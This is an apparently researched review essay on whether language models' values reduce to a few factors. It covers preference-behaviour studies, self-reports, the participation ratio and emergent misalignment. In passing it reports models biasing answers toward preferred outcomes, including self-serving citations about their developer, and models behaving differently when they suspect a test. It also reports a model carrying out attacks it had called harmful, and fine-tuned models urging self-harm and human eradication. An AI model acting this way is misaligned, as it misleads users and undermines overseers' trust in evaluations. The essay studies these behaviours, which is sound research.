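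Depending on the model, 4 to 19 principal components explained 70% of the variance in these vectors. That is few, because 377 unrelated vectors of equal length would require more than 260. These counts aren't directly comparable with the two components for Schwartz's values, because hundreds of characters can vary along far more dimensions than ten values can.

The first component runs from fantastical characters to roles such as reviewer and consultant, and the order of roles along it is similar in all three models (correlations above 0.92). The default assistant is close to one end of this component but nearer the middle of the other leading components. Lu and colleagues define the Assistant Axis as the default assistant's average activations minus the average of the role vectors. Steering the models away from the assistant's end made them more likely to take on other identities.

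Gemma was the only one of the three models that the researchers could examine before post-training. The base model's principal components were nearly identical to those of the trained version, which suggests that post-training moves a model within a space of characters it has already learned, without creating new dimensions. However, the researchers fed the base model answers that the trained version had written. A match was more likely because both models processed the same text, and the test can't show whether the base model would produce the same characters by itself. The characters differ in tone and vocabulary as well as in values, so the range of 4 to 19 is not a count of values.

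### What a direction establishes

When a probe finds a direction for a value, the activations contain information about that value. They would also contain this information if the model understood the value without holding it. To summarise a novel about a tyrant, for example, a model has to represent the desire for power.

Steering provides stronger evidence, because it shows that changing the activations changes the output. However, it may push activations further than they normally go, so it shows what a model can express, but not how much a value influences its normal behaviour. The direction that best predicts a concept may also contain parts that do nothing. In a Gemma model, *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) found that the difference between two average activations had a large component that neither helped identify the concept nor changed behaviour.

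The number of directions also depends on how many values the researchers list. Han, Lim and colleagues found ten directions because they started with a list of ten values, and a list of 19 would have given them 19. To show that two directions represent independent values, researchers would have to change one direction and find that the model's choices involving the other value stay the same.

### Open-ended choices and donation advice

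Mazeika and colleagues tested models' behaviour with a method only slightly different from forced choice. They asked open-ended questions, such as which painting the model would save from a fire at a particular museum, and checked whether the answer was the option with the highest fitted utility. The share of answers that matched this option rose with capability (correlation 0.873 with MMLU scores) and exceeded 60% in the largest models, compared with 36.6% for Llama 3.1 8B.

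If each question had ten plausible answers, random choice would be right 10% of the time, so 60% would be a strong result. But familiarity could explain part of it, because a famous painting is likely to come to mind first and also to be preferred in most comparisons. The test shows that the ranking holds when the question format changes, but it still measures only the model's statements about what it would do.

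In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested five leading models from two unnamed companies. Each model compared 72 possible donation recipients in pairs and ranked 36 of them directly. The two rankings correlated at 0.91 to 0.92. The researchers then measured, in separate conversations, whether these preferences predicted what the models did.

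| Behaviour | Relation to the model's preferences |
|---|---|
| Advising a user which of two recipients to support | correlations of 0.94–0.98 |
| Advising a user how to divide $100,000 | correlations of 0.80–0.91 |
| Refusing to give donation advice | more refusals for less-preferred recipients, correlations of 0.57–0.83 |
| Answering reading questions to win money for a recipient | two models more accurate for preferred recipients, one less accurate, two with no clear difference |
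| Solving multi-step tasks with tools to win money for a recipient | no significant difference in any model |

The first result is less impressive than it looks, because "Which do you prefer?" and "Which should I donate to?" may be two versions of the same question. The models' pairwise preferences matched their pairwise advice more closely than they matched their direct rankings. The prompt also acknowledged that the decision was subjective, which may have encouraged the models to use their own preferences. The refusals are less similar to the original question, but they and the low rankings could have a common cause, without one causing the other. If training teaches models to avoid controversial organisations, they may both rank those organisations low and refuse to discuss them.

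Preferences hardly affected the quality of the models' work. In the model with the clearest effect, accuracy on 9,427 yes-or-no questions ranged from 88.9% for the least-preferred recipients to 89.5% for the most-preferred. The experiment on multi-step tasks could not have detected such a small difference. It had 1,325 runs on each side of the comparison for general assistant tasks and 400 for hacking challenges. If the runs were independent and about half succeeded, a difference would have to reach roughly 4 percentage points on the assistant tasks and 7 on the hacking challenges to be statistically significant.

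Slama and colleagues suggest that training for helpfulness may override preferences when a model is doing a task for a user. They also kept the models' reasoning to a minimum, so the results concern automatic responses more than deliberate plans. According to a later abstract, they did not measure sandbagging (deliberate underperformance), although concern about it motivated the study.

### Incentives for better work

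In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman tested whether models write better when success would bring about something they prefer. They first fitted seven models' utilities for public policies and for saving lives across different religions, countries and animal species. Each model then wrote essays, grant proposal summaries and technical incident reports, and translated Chinese text.

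The prompt described a competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's text won. For each comparison, the model wrote one text for an outcome from the top third of its own ranking and another for an outcome from the bottom third. Three language models judged which text was better without seeing the outcomes, reading each pair in both orders. There were 8,400 pairs in all. Zhou and Ackerman also varied other parts of the prompt to check that the models could write better and that the judges would detect the improvement.

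| Change to the prompt | How often the text with the change won, excluding ties |
|---|---|
| High-utility outcome instead of a low-utility one | 51.2% |
| Instruction to make a special effort | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer instead of a "skilled" one | 61.2% |
| Harmful cause instead of no stated cause | 40.5% |

The first result has a 95% interval of 48.7% to 53.6%, so it is compatible with no effect. If quality is normally distributed with the same spread under both prompts, and the judges always pick the better text, a win rate of p corresponds to a quality difference of √2 × Φ⁻¹(p) standard deviations. On these assumptions, the effort instruction improved the texts by about 1.04 standard deviations, while a preferred outcome improved them by at most 0.13, the value at the upper end of the interval.

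This is good evidence against a large incentive effect in these tasks. Values may still affect the models' work, since harmful causes made the texts worse. But Zhou and Ackerman chose causes that training had probably taught models to avoid, and they removed outright refusals before comparing the texts. The lower quality could therefore reflect a trained aversion to such requests rather than the causes' place in the model's own ranking.

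The null result also depends on whether the models treated the incentive as real. They may not have, because essay competitions rarely decide whether thousands of people live. In *do llms have desires*, an online discussion of the experiment, one commenter said it is hard to mention such stakes while keeping an essay task realistic. The reply agreed that researchers must balance realism against the risk of telling a model what they want from it.

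Games avoid part of this problem because each choice directly affects the payoffs. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) fitted preferences to models' answers and used them to predict choices in the last round of several games, where there are no later rounds to plan for. The models' own payoffs consistently differed from the predictions. For partners' payoffs and environmental outcomes, the differences depended on the game and the model. So preferences measured in one setting may not carry over to another, even when the behaviour is itself a choice.

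### Preferences that bias answers

Some experiments find a much larger effect of preferences. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked models to rate 100 leisure activities, such as a hike or a hunting trip, from 0 to 100. In new conversations, they asked the models to pick randomly between two of these activities to settle a debate among friends. GPT-5.5's ratings correlated at 0.82 with how often it picked each activity. Giving the model a clock as a source of randomness reduced the correlation only to 0.53, because the model often decided how to interpret the time after seeing it. A coin-flip tool reduced the correlation to 0.14. Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 showed no bias at their highest reasoning setting.

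The ratings may partly reflect what models think is good for users, since the two are closely related. But the models' preferences also influenced their answers to factual questions. When asked to estimate the number of spots on all living giraffes, most models tended to give higher estimates if the user mentioned that an answer above some threshold would trigger a donation to a good cause than if an answer below it would. When a user asked for research on choosing a job, Claude Fable 5 cited a paper, which makes dull jobs sound more promising, in 50% of its answers if the new job was at Anthropic, its developer, and in 15% if the user was thinking of leaving Anthropic.

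These results are compatible with the weak incentive effects. In the giraffe question, the model can bring about the preferred outcome just by changing a number, and there is no precise answer to check it against. In the writing competition, it would have to write a better text, which ordinary training already rewards whatever the sponsor funds. In an exploratory result, however, Betley and colleagues found that models put more effort into completing a money transfer when they favoured the recipient. Preferences may therefore affect effort in some tasks, particularly when the model can decide how long to keep trying.

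### Self-descriptions and behaviour in 25 models

Human personality tests might predict models' behaviour poorly because they measure the wrong traits. Contreras therefore wrote 300 items about things language models do, such as adding disclaimers, agreeing too readily or refusing harmless requests. Of these, 240 were statements about the model for it to rate, and 60 were situations with four possible responses. Twenty-five models from 17 developers answered every item 30 times.

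A factor analysis of the 240 statements produced five factors. Contreras then collected 2,500 answers to 20 ordinary user requests and had 151 people rate a sample of 300 answers on the same five traits. The last column of the table shows how well the models' self-descriptions matched these ratings.

| Factor | What high-scoring models say they do | Correlation with people's ratings |
|---|---|---|
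| Responsiveness | adapt to the user and give organised, engaged answers | 0.18 |
| Deference | keep to the request and withhold judgement | −0.10 |
| Guardedness | act cautiously and refuse ambiguous requests | −0.14 |
| Boldness | give original, confident and opinionated answers | 0.10 |
| Verbosity | add disclaimers, introductions and further offers | 0.40 |

Noise in the human ratings lowers these correlations, but a perfect self-description could still have reached 0.55 to 0.78. Guardedness gives the clearest evidence, because people rated it more reliably than any other trait. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as much less guarded than the average model, while people rated it as slightly more guarded than average. Verbosity is a partial exception, though with only 25 models its correlation could be due to chance. The models' rankings on items asking for a response to a situation were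 also almost unrelated to their rankings on self-descriptions of the same tendencies (average correlation −0.07).

The five factors are stable, since they reappeared in a separate half of the runs and in an analysis of the models' average answers, which removes the variation between runs. The choice of five is less certain. A standard method that compares the data with random numbers suggested 19 factors, but Contreras judged that these included small factors produced by the measurement method, and compared only solutions with five to nine. The final questionnaire keeps 100 of the 240 statements, so some independent differences between models may have been lost with the other 140. The five factors describe conversational habits more than values.

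*Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* gives a reason not to dismiss self-reports entirely. In people too, broad traits predict specific acts only weakly, and questions about specific intentions usually predict behaviour better. By that standard, asking a model whether it would refuse a given request is a fairer test than asking how cautious it is in general. Even so, the correlations between self-reports and behaviour are low, so we cannot use the number of factors in models' self-descriptions to estimate how many ways their behaviour differs.

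### Test awareness

A model may also answer differently because it suspects a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic's investigations found Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 to be the most situationally aware of its recent models, which includes recognising when they are being tested. A bare question about which lives matter more, or a page of items about honesty, looks more like a test than most requests do. A newer model's answers to such questions may therefore show what it thinks is the right answer in a test, as with social desirability.

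A model can suspect a test without changing its behaviour. In Anthropic's audit of Mythos 5.2, a judge model linked internal signs of test awareness to a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts. cheema notes that Anthropic says little about how large these changes were or which way they went. A model that suspects a test could become more careful, or it could take a real situation less seriously. Direct questions may not reveal such changes. AISI's investigation of a security incident, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), found that Mythos 5, an earlier model, frequently carried out attacks in situations where, when asked directly, it said that doing so would harm real people.

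Test awareness could also distort the findings about coherence and factors. A model that recognises every value question as a test can apply the same idea of a good answer each time, which would make its choices more coherent. If several models share that idea, they will also appear to differ less, and perhaps along fewer dimensions. Researchers could check for this by fitting utilities separately to choices made with and without signs of test awareness. If a model showed these signs almost every time, however, few choices without them would be left to analyse.

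## Whether few factors mean few degrees of freedom

A few factors may summarise how today's models differ, but developers would need several further premises to conclude that only a few things have to go right when they train the next one.

### The argument in its strongest form

1. A few factors explain most of the variance in the values that models express.
2. The models in the sample differ in all the ways in which trained models could differ.
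3. Whatever the factors leave out hardly affects whether a model's values are acceptable.
4. Values vary together because something inside each model links them, so training can't easily change one alone.
5. Therefore only a few things must go right in training.

The argument depends mostly on the fourth premise, and there is a good case for it. A language model learns from human text which values occur together in one person. Post-training then selects one of the characters the model can already play, and the model takes on that character's values. A model trained to be patient and honest might therefore acquire dozens of related values without seeing examples of them. Lu and colleagues needed relatively few components to describe most of the differences between hundreds of characters, and a few dimensions again dominated when they repeated the analysis with 240 traits, such as "calm" and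 "flippant". If every model draws on the same set of characters, the developer's main task is to pick the right character.

### Values on which every model agrees

The second premise fails in a very simple case. Suppose four models score as follows on a scale from 0 to 10:

| | Honesty | Protecting life | Warmth | Playfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 9 | 9 | 2 | 1 |
| Model B | 9 | 9 | 4 | 2 |
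| Model C | 9 | 9 | 6 | 3 |
| Model D | 9 | 9 | 8 | 4 |

Honesty and protecting life never vary, and playfulness is always half of warmth, so one component explains 100% of the variance. Honesty and protecting life contribute nothing to that component, but whoever trains a fifth model still has to get both right. Suppose that model scores 1 on honesty, 9 on protecting life, 5 on warmth and 2.5 on playfulness. Adding it produces two components, and the larger one, honesty, explains 67% of the variance.

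The original table is compatible with anywhere from one to four degrees of freedom. If warmth and playfulness are linked and the other two values can each go wrong separately, there are three. If the developers happened to choose half as much playfulness as warmth, there are four. If a single fault in training would spoil all four values, there is one.

Real samples probably have the same problem, because developers choose which models to release and try to fix obvious faults first. The values that matter most may therefore vary least. Plisiecki and colleagues also removed every item that all the models answered identically. This is normal, since a constant answer can't correlate with anything, but the resulting components don't reflect that agreement.

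### What limits the number of components

The number of components can't exceed the number of models minus one, so a sample of four models can show at most three, even if the researchers measure a thousand unrelated values.

The choice of questions also affects the components. A value can't produce a component if no question is about it, and adding questions about a value makes its component larger. Suppose three values are independent and equally variable. With one question about each, every component explains a third of the variance. If the researchers instead ask the same models ten equivalent questions about the first value and one about each of the others, the first component explains 10/12, or 83%.

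### The participation ratio

One way to turn a list of components into a single number is the participation ratio. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*, define it as

PR = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …),

where each λ is the variance of one component. If D components have equal variance and the rest have none, the ratio is D. A further component with very little variance hardly changes it.

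For the 45 questionnaire scores of the fifty models, the first three components explained 47.1%, 12.0% and 6.8% of the variance, and the next two explained 8.1% together. Assume that those two are equal and that the remaining 26% is spread evenly over forty components. The shares add up to 1, so the ratio is 1 divided by the sum of their squares:

0.471² + 0.120² + 0.068² + 2 × 0.0405² + 40 × 0.0065² = 0.246

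PR = 1/0.246 = 4.1

The assumption about the last 26% makes little difference, because after squaring, the largest component accounts for 90% of the sum and the forty smallest for less than 1%. Putting that 26% into as few components as possible would give 3.9.

An index based on entropy gives a very different answer, about 11. *Quantifying spectral information and redundancy in high-dimensional personality taxonomies* uses this index because it gives small components more weight. Chawla and colleagues used the same formula for the effective number of orderings. Counting the components needed to explain 90% of the variance gives 30.

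The size of the table matters too. Chun and colleagues show that, under some simplifying assumptions,

1/measured ratio ≈ 1/rows + 1/columns + 1/true ratio.

With 50 models and 45 scores, a measured ratio of 4.1 corresponds to a true ratio of about 5, so the correction is small. But by the same formula, the ratio measured from a table of this size could be at most about 24, however many dimensions there really were.

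Noise, by contrast, raises the ratio. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026), a study of models' internal representations, explains that noise adds roughly equal variance in every direction, which pulls the ratio towards the number of columns. Suppose 100 items all measure one value and half of the variance in each answer is noise. Without noise the ratio would be 1, but the measured ratio is 3.9.

Averaging answers before the analysis lowers the ratio again, because it removes noise and sometimes real differences. In the follow-up analysis of the fifty models, the components of the single items imply a ratio between 14 and 18. If the noise in single answers is spread evenly over the components, subtracting it leaves a ratio of about 6 or 7. The same models therefore have a ratio of 4, 6 or 17, depending on how one prepares their answers.

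The ratio is more useful for comparing two tables of the same shape. In *Answering the persona, not the person*, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini answered 15 attitude questions as thousands of real survey participants, based on a description of each. The ratio was 9.67 for the participants' own answers, 5.03 for Gemini's and 5.31 for GPT-5-mini's. This fits the idea that a character ties a model's attitudes together, even more tightly than people's attitudes are. But some of the gap could be noise, since random variation in people's answers would raise their ratio.

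### Why 4 is not the number of things that must go right

If n independent values each have a 90% chance of coming out acceptably, the chance that all of them do is 0.9ⁿ. Using the participation ratio as n, which gives 0.9⁴, or 66%, would be a mistake even if the questionnaires measured values well.

The ratio describes how the models in a sample differ, but n must also include the values on which they agree. In the table of four models, the ratio is 1, which would suggest a 90% chance of success. If honesty and protecting life can each fail separately, the chance is 0.9³, or 73%.

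It is also unclear what would count as an acceptable score on a component. A component is a weighted sum of values, so a model can have an ordinary score on it and do terribly on one of those values. If honesty and warmth both raise the score, for instance, a very warm liar may score the same as an honest model of average warmth.

Variance doesn't measure importance. Suppose models' scores for warmth have a standard deviation of 2, and their scores for refusing to help build weapons have a standard deviation of 0.2. Warmth then has a hundred times the variance, although a small drop in the refusal score could do far more damage. Standardising the scores would give the two values equal weight, which still wouldn't reflect their importance. The third premise needs evidence about consequences, which factor analysis doesn't provide.

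### Retraining a model on a citizens' assembly

Interventions test the fourth premise more directly. Suppose researchers trained copies of one model, each to change a different value, and measured how all the values shifted. If the values were independent, only the targeted value would change in each copy, whereas if a single quantity governed them all, they would shift in the same proportions in every copy.

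Mazeika and colleagues changed many preferences at once when they retrained Llama 3.1 8B on the votes of a simulated citizens' assembly. They formed 12,746 pairwise questions from 373 outcomes, and Llama 3.3 70B voted on each question as six citizens with randomly assigned party affiliations. The smaller model was trained to reproduce the split of votes on 10,196 of the questions. On the other 2,550, its agreement with the majority rose from 73.2% to 90.6%.

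This is good evidence against the second premise. This modest amount of training moved the model out of the cluster that most other models form on the map of policy preferences, so learning from similar text does not make similar preferences inevitable. A preference that hardly varies across the models sampled today could therefore vary across future models.

The experiment provides much less evidence about links between values. Outcomes appeared in about 55 training questions each on average, so the model could learn each one's place in the ranking directly, and the test questions were mostly new pairings of familiar outcomes. A model could have reached 90.6% with 373 separately adjustable utilities, or with five adjustable weights if some setting of those weights came close to the assembly's ranking. The training also penalised changes in the model's activations on ordinary text, which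 may have limited side effects. A better test would train the model towards an unfamiliar combination of values, such as left-wing views on health care and right-wing views on immigration, and check whether it learns this as easily as a familiar one.

### Emergent misalignment

Training a model on one narrow task sometimes changes much of its other behavior. The best-known example comes from *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, which Betley, Warncke and colleagues published in *Nature* in January 2026. As Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) recount in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, that team fine-tuned GPT-4o only on insecure code. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, which researchers call emergent misalignment. It told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick money and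 advocated the eradication of humanity.

Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight open models on each of 13 narrow datasets, such as bad legal advice or wrong answers in mathematics. They measured eight kinds of bad behaviour on topics outside the training data. In the table, 0 means no change and 1 means the behaviour rose as far as it could. CBRN means help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

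| Model | Average of all eight | Deception | Abusive content | CBRN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 14B | 0.565 | 0.641 | 0.644 | 0.176 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.306 | 0.446 | 0.311 | 0.080 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.079 | 0.425 | 0.046 | 0.000 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

The harmful content of the data caused most of this shift. The average shift across all eight models was 0.233, compared with −0.023 for harmless versions of the datasets.

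Across the 104 combinations of model and dataset, one component explained 77.5% of the variance, and all eight behaviours increased with it. The participation ratio was 1.63, compared with 7.38 when Domingues and colleagues shuffled the data. These results seem to strongly support the fourth premise.

However, they had first subtracted each dataset's average shifts, so the component mainly reflects how strongly the same training affected different models. Qwen3.8 hardly changed, perhaps because the fine-tuning method reached only part of its unusual architecture, while Ministral got worse at almost everything. Models that differ only in how easily training changes them would produce a component like this, whether or not their values were linked.

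Comparisons between individual fine-tuned models show more separation. Researchers usually summarise emergent misalignment as the share of bad answers to eight standard questions. Domingues and colleagues found 1,317 pairs of fine-tuned models with identical shares, but the two models in the typical pair differed by 0.28 on at least one of the eight behaviours, four times what measurement error would produce. Gemma 4 mainly became more deceptive, although the contrast with its other behaviours is smaller than the table suggests. It already behaved deceptively in 70% of cases, so its shift of 0.425 amounts to only 12 percentage points, and no other behaviour rose by more than 7 points.

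The smaller components also show why the third premise is wrong. Deception dominates the second component, which explains 9.8% of the variance, and CBRN dominates the third, which explains 4.1%. Keeping only the first component would discard much of the information about whether a model helps people build weapons.

### Opinions that come in packages

A change can spread to other topics even when the training data is harmless. In *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 200 economics questions with either right-leaning or left-leaning answers. The answers were dry and defensible, and mentioned no parties or politicians. The models still shifted on criminal justice, the environment and cultural taste, by an average of 0.19 to the right or 0.17 to the left on a scale from 0 to 1. Their answers to control questions, such as whether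 jigsaw puzzles are relaxing, barely changed.

These packages resemble human ones. Models trained to prefer country music moved right, and models trained to prefer pop and hip-hop moved left. A model trained to answer like a snobbish lover of classical music moved right on some subjects but left on the environment. Graham and colleagues suggest that the model infers what kind of person would give the training answers and then answers other questions as that person. This is the mechanism behind the fourth premise, but some of the spread seems to come from the word "right" itself. The right-trained models also chose physical directions such as "right" and "starboard" more often (about 54% of the time, compared with 47% before training).

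Opinions that shift together in training can also separate. When Graham and colleagues mixed in an equal amount of ordinary assistant data, the left-trained model kept about half of its shift and still differed significantly in all ten categories of opinion, while the right-trained model differed significantly in only two. In Gemma 3, the effects were much smaller even without the added data, at 0.04 to the right and 0.09 to the left.

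Two similar findings are harder to interpret. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) reports that training a Qwen model to support certain teams changed its political answers. Those answers also became less certain, which could account for part of the change. In *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026), training a model on survey answers about one topic brought its answers closer to people's on nearly all the other topics. The model may simply have learned to spread its answers over the options as people do.

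### Whether the links can be broken

If emergent misalignment came from a single internal switch between good and evil, different harmful datasets should push a model in the same direction. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) found that only some do. In an Olmo model, bad medical advice and risky financial advice changed the activations in similar directions (0.77, where 1 means identical), but the directions for bad medical advice and insecure code were unrelated (−0.04).

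The fine-tuned model's answers also tended to be less harmful on prompts further from the training data. Li and colleagues measured this distance for 822 prompts, using the original model's activations, and found an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness. They averaged the answers in groups of up to 20 prompts, so the relation for single prompts is weaker. Rewriting a dataset in another format, such as by turning advice into code, cut the rate of misaligned answers by about half. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, also reproduced the effect but found it very sensitive to superficial features of the data. Fine-tuning can even change a model's behavior in opposite directions on different topics. In *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (2026), it made models riskier in many categories but made two of the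 models safer, on average, on copyright.

It may still be hard to keep a change narrow with ordinary training. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) tested several learning schedules and found no strong case of a model that learned the narrow task equally well and stayed better behaved elsewhere. More targeted methods do better. *Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) identified some neurons that affect a model's stance on many political topics and others that affect only one. A fine-tuning method based on inhibiting neurons reduced how much a change in stance on one topic spread to the others.

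*Steering Geometry* (Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues, 2026) is the study closest to the ideal experiment, though it steers activations instead of retraining the model. It steered two small models towards each of 20 values in turn and measured how often they then chose answers that fit each of the other 19. It compared two steering methods. The first derives a direction from the difference in activations between answers that express the value and answers that don't. This method tended to raise compatible values and lower opposing ones, as Schwartz's circle predicts. The second searches for a change that makes the model give the desired answers. It moved the target value about as well, but its effects on the other values were almost unrelated to the circle's predictions.

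The side effects of changing a value therefore depend on the method as well as the model. That weakens the fourth premise, which treats the links between values as a property of the model alone. The second kind of steering may still move other values, though less predictably, so this doesn't establish that the values are independent. Post-training may also make the values follow the human pattern less closely. In one Qwen model, the best match between the steering directions and the circle fell from a correlation of 0.51 before instruction tuning to 0.33 after.

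Even strong links between values would not make training safe, because they would raise both the chance that every value comes out well and the chance that all of them fail together. If many values were independent, it would be almost impossible for all of them to fail.
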